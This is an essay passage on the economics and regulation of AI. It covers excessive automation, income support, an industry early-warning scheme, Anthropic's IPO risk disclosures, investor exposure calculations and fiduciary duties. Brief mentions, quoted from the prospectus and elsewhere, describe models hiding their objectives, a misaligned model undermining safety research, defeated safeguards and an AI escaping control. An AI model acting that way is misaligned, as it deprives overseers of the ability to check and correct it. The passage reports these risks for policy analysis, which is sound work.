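Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, saving $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest in the sector, so the sector loses $35 of sales. If the sector has ten equal companies, the one that automated loses only $3.50 of that. Each further task costs more to adapt for AI. A company acting alone will keep automating until adapting the next task costs $66.50, but the ten companies together would make the most profit by stopping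 at $35. In general, with a saving of *s*, lost sales of *ℓ* and *N* companies, each company stops at *s* − *ℓ*/*N*, while their combined profit is highest at *s* − *ℓ*.

In this model, a tax of $31.50 on each automated task would close the gap. A universal basic income would not, because it raises living standards without changing how much a company saves by replacing a worker. More competition makes the problem worse, since each company then bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

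This theory depends on lost sales that nobody has measured. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such a tax. In its simulated labour market, cheap AI lets companies expand, which keeps people employed. The added unemployment ranges from 7.2 percentage points, when lower prices attract few extra customers, to almost nothing when they attract many. A tax that raised the price of AI could therefore eliminate jobs in some industries. Officials would also struggle to count automated tasks at a company that had dismissed nobody and was growing without hiring.

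Income support has a large practical advantage over the tax because a government can pay it without determining why people lost work. An unemployed graduate needs help whether the cause is AI, remote work or a weak economy. But a payment does not replace the training people get in a first job. If companies hire few juniors for several years, they will later have fewer experienced staff to choose from.

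Competition policy is better suited to the financial risk than to the risk to jobs. With more AI suppliers, one faulty model would be less likely to affect every bank, though models trained on the same data might still react alike. But competition could worsen job losses by making AI cheaper, which increases excessive automation in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) also draws on bank regulation, proposing an industry-wide early-warning system for the models that AI developers use internally. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government clearing house, which would pass the reports to teams with agreed response plans. The clearing house would also look for patterns across companies, such as one method of defeating safeguards that worked on two developers' models. The system would not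 cover jobs or banks' trading models, but it shows how a regulator could respond to risks that add up across companies.

The second part of the scheme would require stronger precautions as risk grew. One of its measures multiplies the computation used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and one for how many systems and people it can affect. If a developer connected a model to more of its systems and the second score rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the measured risk would rise eightfold. A test of the model alone would not detect that increase, because the model itself would not have changed. Requirements would also tighten when AI abilities were advancing quickly across the industry, much as bank regulators can demand more capital during a credit boom.

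Nobody has tried the scheme, and Mehta acknowledges its weaknesses. Developers could manipulate the scores, and precise-looking numbers might give false assurance. A central bank can lend to a bank in trouble, but no institution could do anything equivalent after an AI system had escaped control.

Governments could decide in advance to extend unemployment benefits, or to start subsidizing training for new staff, once young people's employment had fallen by a set amount. Help would then arrive before economists had agreed on the cause. It would sometimes arrive when AI was not responsible, but this would waste little money if the recipients were out of work anyway.

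### The argument for accepting disruption

A rule against every tool that lets nine people do the work of ten would save jobs, but it would also prevent the productivity gain, which comes from needing fewer people for the same work. Severe misuse, by contrast, can be separated from useful work, since a model can refuse to help with a pathogen and still do a company's accounts. On this view, disruption is a normal part of progress, and a filter strong enough to prevent it would leave everyone poorer.

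Restricting AI to prevent job losses would also make people poorer, but forecasts of how much differ more than tenfold. Cecchetti and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will raise productivity by 0.05% to 0.06% a year over the next decade, and another of 0.7% a year. After ten years, the first would add about $500 a year to US output per person and the second about $6,000. Giving up $500 might be reasonable to avoid a wave of unemployment, but $6,000 would pay for a lot of retraining and income support.

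Earlier technologies also give some reason for patience. Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market — Yet* (2025) reports a study by Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution that compared how the mix of American jobs changed after the arrival of computers, the internet and ChatGPT. The changes in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release did not look much different from the earlier ones. AI has become far more capable since then, so the comparison needs repeating. Earlier technologies may also be a poor guide if AI learns to do new jobs as quickly as companies create them.

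The argument is much weaker for finance. When 20 banks sell the same bonds in an afternoon, the resulting crash is not what makes their models useful, so rules could prevent it without sacrificing much. For jobs, the argument is a good reason not to block AI tools, but it is not a reason to refuse compensation to the people who lose out because of them. The gains from the tools could help pay for that compensation.

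*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, so early figures may overstate the eventual damage. But Lambert and Schindler point out that people who enter the job market in a bad year can suffer lasting harm to their careers. Jobs that appear in 2032 may come too late for someone who graduated in 2026.

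## What regulation does and does not do for investors

Investors in AI companies hope to profit from changes that threaten other people's jobs, but they also take on some of the technology's dangers. Anthropic described those dangers in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, before its initial public offering. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages are about risk. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

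Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says that its models write a large share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to control it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company also says that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to insure the worst case.

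Anthropic also lists regulation as a danger to its business. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* identifies the "evolving and uncertain regulatory and political environment" as the most likely source of trouble in the near future. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reports that the company fears "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety. The company has some reason for this fear. Nolan reports that a district court found that the government's actions against Anthropic over military uses of its models were retaliatory, but that in September an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

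Companies that go public commonly disclose many risks, partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over a loss they were warned about, so a long list of dangers is not a forecast. thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks it understates the danger, mentioning extinction only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, which is much starker than the filing's wording.

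Securities law requires a company to tell investors what might cost them money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that harm to anyone else appears in the filing only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering risks to people who don't own shares. This would also be useful to many shareholders, because an AI disaster could harm them or damage other things they own.

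### How investors responded

The warnings did not deter buyers. Orders exceeded $500 billion, according to Bloomberg figures in Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*, about six times the value of the shares initially offered. Investors often request more shares than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic marketed the shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83. The sale eventually raised $93.5 billion, the most of any public offering on record.

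The price then swung wildly. These figures come from Mint and from *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German investors' guide.

| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 25 November, lowest point | $73.85 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |

Most explanations for the fall were ordinary financial ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* mentions high valuations across the AI industry, the cost of data centres, rising interest rates, sales by insiders and competition from cheap open-weight models. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, reports that most of Vanguard's self-directed clients stayed out of the offering. People avoid new shares for many reasons,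 so this does not show that those clients feared a catastrophe.

Between 25 November and 3 December the share price rose by 64%. Nobody learned anything in those eight days that could have changed the long-run danger from AI by a comparable amount. When a share moves this much for other reasons, observers can infer very little from its price about whether investors think a disaster has become slightly more likely or a new law slightly more effective.

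### An accident, a clampdown or a catastrophe

An investor in AI can lose money through an accident at a company they have invested in, an industry-wide clampdown after an accident elsewhere, or a catastrophe that damages almost every asset. Regulation affects each of these risks differently.

Rules on testing, containment and security can make an accident at the company less likely. They can also increase what an accident would cost the company, although fines would be a small part of that cost. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the year to September at $35 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would therefore be about $1 billion, or 0.07% of the $1.5 trillion at which the offering valued the company. An order to withdraw its best model would cost far more. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in the filing that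 it might have to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense" after discovering what they can do.

A careful company cannot protect its owners from a crackdown that follows someone else's mistake. Kansai Electric did not own the Fukushima plant, and its own reactors were undamaged. It still lost more than half its market value in the two years after the accident, as Japan kept most reactors shut. If an AI model from any developer contributed to thousands of deaths, frightened legislators might well ban whole classes of models within days.

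Rules adopted before an accident can reduce the risk that one company's accident leads to a clampdown on all of them. They make an accident at a careless rival less likely, and they give officials records they can use to distinguish that rival from other companies. Without such records, the easiest response is to stop everybody. But the same rules create the powers that officials would use in a clampdown, and a government may use those powers for political reasons.

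The length of a stoppage matters most. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so losing all sales for three weeks at that pace would cost about $3.9 billion, or 0.3% of the company's value at the offer price. The suspension in June lasted nearly that long but covered only the most advanced models. Shareholders have paid mainly for profits they expect years from now, so they can absorb a short suspension much more easily than a permanent ban. They benefit if officials have a way to impose a short suspension instead of a ban.

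Spreading money across many companies doesn't protect investors from a catastrophe that damages all of them. A large pension fund owns shares across nearly the whole economy, so the harm a reckless developer does to others falls partly on the fund's other holdings. Effective rules reduce this risk more than any change the fund can make to its portfolio. Bad rules could increase it by moving development to less careful companies or by leading people to trust dangerous systems.

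| Exposure | Does owning other assets help? | Rules can lower it by | Rules can raise it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident at the company | Yes | Requiring tests, containment and security | Adding fines and withdrawal orders to the cost |
| Clampdown after another company's accident | Yes, outside AI | Preventing the accident; showing who was careful | Giving officials powers they may overuse |
| Catastrophe that hits most assets | Hardly | Stopping or delaying dangerous systems | Displacing development; false assurance |

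### Who gains from a costly rule

Whether a shareholder should welcome a strict rule depends a good deal on what else they own. Suppose a rule immediately cuts an AI developer's value by 10% but halves a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make the developer worthless and reduce the value of all other assets by 20%. This example ignores discounting, so a gain in ten years counts as much as one today.

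For an investor with 3% of their wealth in the developer, the rule has a one-time cost of 10% of that stake, or 0.3% of their wealth. In a catastrophe, they would lose the whole stake and a fifth of the other 97%, for a total of 22.4% of their wealth. The rule lowers the chance of this loss by half a percentage point a year, an expected gain of about 0.11% of their wealth a year, which covers the cost in about 2.7 years.

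Someone who owns nothing but the developer pays 10% of their wealth and gains about 0.5% a year, so they need about 20 years. In general, if *w* is the share of the portfolio in the developer, the rule pays for itself after

100*w* / (1 + 4*w*) years.

| Share of wealth in the developer | Cost now | Yearly gain | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% | 0.11% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.14% | 7 |
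| 30% | 3% | 0.22% | 14 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |

The row for 30% may describe an ordinary index investor fairly well. A rule on frontier models could also reduce the value of the companies that make the chips and run the data centres, which make up a large part of the American stock market. If the rule cut the value of all AI-related shares by 10% and a catastrophe would make them worthless, someone with 30% of their money in those shares would wait 14 years.

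Discounting widens the difference. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a gain of 0.5% every year forever is worth 10% today, so the sole owner would only just recover the cost over an unlimited future. At any higher rate, they would never recover it. The investor with 3% would still break even in about three years.

The result also depends on how well the rule works. If it cut the risk by a tenth instead of a half, the investor with 3% would need 13 years and the sole owner would need 100. Nobody knows the true figures for any real rule. The calculation counts only money, but a catastrophe that destroyed a fifth of the world's wealth would probably kill many people, including some investors.

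Even so, the example suggests why a company's founders and its outside shareholders might disagree about regulation. A founder's wealth is usually concentrated in the company, while a pension fund's is spread widely. But Anthropic's founders want stricter rules than most of their competitors do, so financial interest isn't the only thing that decides a person's view.

### Why share prices may miss the worst risks

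If markets priced the danger from AI accurately, governments could treat a fall in AI shares as a sign that a disaster was becoming more likely. This might work for an accident at one company, because traders who expect the accident can sell borrowed shares, buy them back at a lower price afterwards and keep the difference. Their selling lowers the price before the accident happens.

This does not work for human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone next year. Selling Anthropic's shares to buy government bonds would not help them if that happened, because both would be worthless. thezvi notes that Anthropic's own shares and bonds would likewise "perform identically" if everyone died. The trader therefore compares Anthropic's shares with government bonds only in the futures where people survive. If those futures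 look very profitable for Anthropic, someone who fears extinction may sensibly buy the shares, and the price will not reflect their fear.

A trader could still profit if other investors became frightened while there was time to spend the money, but that might not happen until it was too late. Betting on a disaster that people survive, such as a cyberattack that cuts share prices by 20%, is easier. But a 1% yearly chance of a 20% loss is an expected loss of only 0.2% a year, which is too small to detect among price movements like those of Anthropic's first fortnight.

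Interest rates might be more informative, because they depend on how people choose between spending now and saving for later. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish develop this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, a working paper that grew out of an essay they published in January 2023. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. People who expect to be much richer soon also have little reason to save, since they will need the money less. Either way, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. In a simple version of the standard model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

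*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *γ* equal to 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise the rate by eight percentage points. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise it by one.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested the growth part of the argument with data from many countries, and found that real rates on inflation-linked bonds tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster long-run growth. For the part about death, they drew on earlier research, including surveys in which people saved less if they thought nuclear war was likely. But long-term real rates were low when they wrote, with 30-year American bonds paying less than 2% above inflation. They concluded that markets did not expect either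 explosive growth or extinction from AI in the next few decades. They suggested that anyone who disagreed could borrow cheaply or bet on higher rates.

This is good evidence that investors in 2023 were not widely expecting an economic explosion, which would have moved rates a lot. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. Long-term real rates rose by about two percentage points during 2022 alone as central banks fought inflation, enough to hide the effect of a 1% annual extinction risk. Jones's baseline is a total risk of 1%, about a decade away. Spread over ten years, that adds only a tenth of a percentage point to rates, which would be even harder to detect.

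Fear of AI may also push interest rates down. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI have a strong reason to save more, and so does anyone who thinks owning capital will soon matter more than earning a wage. Traders who think the market is wrong may have to finance a bet against long-term bonds for years, and most of the world's savings belong to people who have never considered the question.

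A later paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), found that long-term American bond yields typically fell after major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this means that investors expected slower growth after a release or thought extreme outcomes less likely. That is puzzling, because most people in the industry would not describe those launches either way. There were few releases, so other news may explain some of the movement. A government would be unwise to treat calm markets as a sign that safety rules are unnecessary.

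### What investors can do where rules fall short

Investors have the most influence before they hand over their money. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private placement alongside the listing, and a buyer of that size can ask detailed questions. Some useful ones follow from the incidents of 2026:

- How quickly can the company stop a training run after an alarm?
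- Can outside evaluators publish what they find without the company's permission?
- Which test results would make it withhold a model, and has it ever done so?
- How long could it afford to pause?

Anthropic's finances allow a rough answer to the last question. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, puts the company's cloud-computing commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, mostly in contracts it cannot cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, whether or not it trains any models. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that it expected about $79 billion from the offering. Without any revenue, this money would cover the cloud payments for three to five years, ignoring staff and other costs. If the commitments are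 about $800 billion, as thezvi estimates, it would last about two years.

Anthropic could survive a pause of several months, and the listing has made that easier. In his message on the day of the listing, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". But by thezvi's reading, the prospectus says that slowing frontier AI development has to happen across the industry, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI. An investor could reasonably ask whether the message or the prospectus would guide the company if a competitor pulled ahead.

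Outside investors have little voting power at Anthropic. A single share, controlled jointly by the founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so an investor who bought every share on the market would still be outvoted. A separate trust elects most of the board. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, notes the company's warning that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors. This arrangement helps safety when it stops impatient shareholders from removing founders who delay a profitable model, but it also stops shareholders from removing founders who release a dangerous one.

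Shareholders have more say at companies with ordinary voting rules, though few of their votes have been about catastrophes. In 2024 American trade unions asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI and what ethical guidelines they follow. The proposals won 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix, unusually high for resolutions that management opposed. The largest fund managers seldom support proposals of this kind. In the year to June 2024, BlackRock backed about 4% of environmental and social proposals from shareholders, and Vanguard backed none of roughly 400 in the United States. Fund managers say they achieve more in private meetings, which may be true, but outsiders cannot reliably count those meetings or judge their results.

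Diversified investors could also press governments for better rules, and in the worked example they have good reason to. Some have begun to speak up. Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that public pension funds had expressed concern about Anthropic's risks to society before it listed. The investors with the most concentrated stakes have been far more active, often in opposing such rules. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI holdings, helped start a political fund in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose what it considers excessive AI regulation.

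The imbalance arises because a pension fund that owns a thousandth of the world's assets pays the whole cost of its own lobbying but receives only about a thousandth of the financial benefit. Other owners benefit in proportion to their holdings without doing anything. A venture capital firm that defeats a rule keeps a much larger share of the gain. Pension funds could reduce the imbalance by sharing the cost of a few specialists to question AI companies and advise legislators on behalf of them all.

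### Whether a fiduciary can rely on regulators

Many of Anthropic's new investors will own its shares through index funds, without having chosen the company themselves. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, and JPMorgan expects index funds to buy about $12.7 billion of its shares as a result, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100*. The managers of such funds and the pension trustees who select them are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act in the interests of the people whose money they manage.

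Pension trustees have a reasonable case for leaving catastrophic AI risk to the government. They cannot test a frontier model, while regulators may have legal access to it and expert staff. Selling an AI company's shares would not make the world safer, because someone else would buy them and the company would carry on. Pension members would also pay for any research the trustees commissioned, and most of the benefit would go to other people. Trustees already rely on regulators to assess the safety of drugs and aircraft, and are not expected to check it themselves before investing.

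Investors can rely on regulation to filter out severe risks only if a regulator has checked for them. Airbus needs an authority to certify a new aircraft before selling it, but no American authority has to approve a frontier AI model. The Securities and Exchange Commission checks that a company selling shares has disclosed its risks, but does not judge whether they are acceptable. American prospectuses have to state that the commission has not approved the shares. Before 2008, many fiduciaries trusted the top ratings on mortgage securities, and their members lost money along with other investors.

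The prospectus makes it harder for a trustee to defend relying entirely on regulation. It contains 93 pages of warnings, including one that insurers might be unable to cover the losses, so a trustee who received it cannot easily claim later that they were not warned. Members who lost their pensions in a disaster might also ask why the fund had never voted on the subject.

A sensible trustee would rely on regulators for what they have examined and investigate the rest. If an independent body had tested a company's containment and published the result, the trustee would have little reason to repeat the work. If it had tested only the finished model, the trustee could ask the company about training and internal use, where several of the year's accidents happened. An index fund cannot sell if the answer is bad, but it can vote against directors where its votes count and tell legislators which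 questions the company would not answer.
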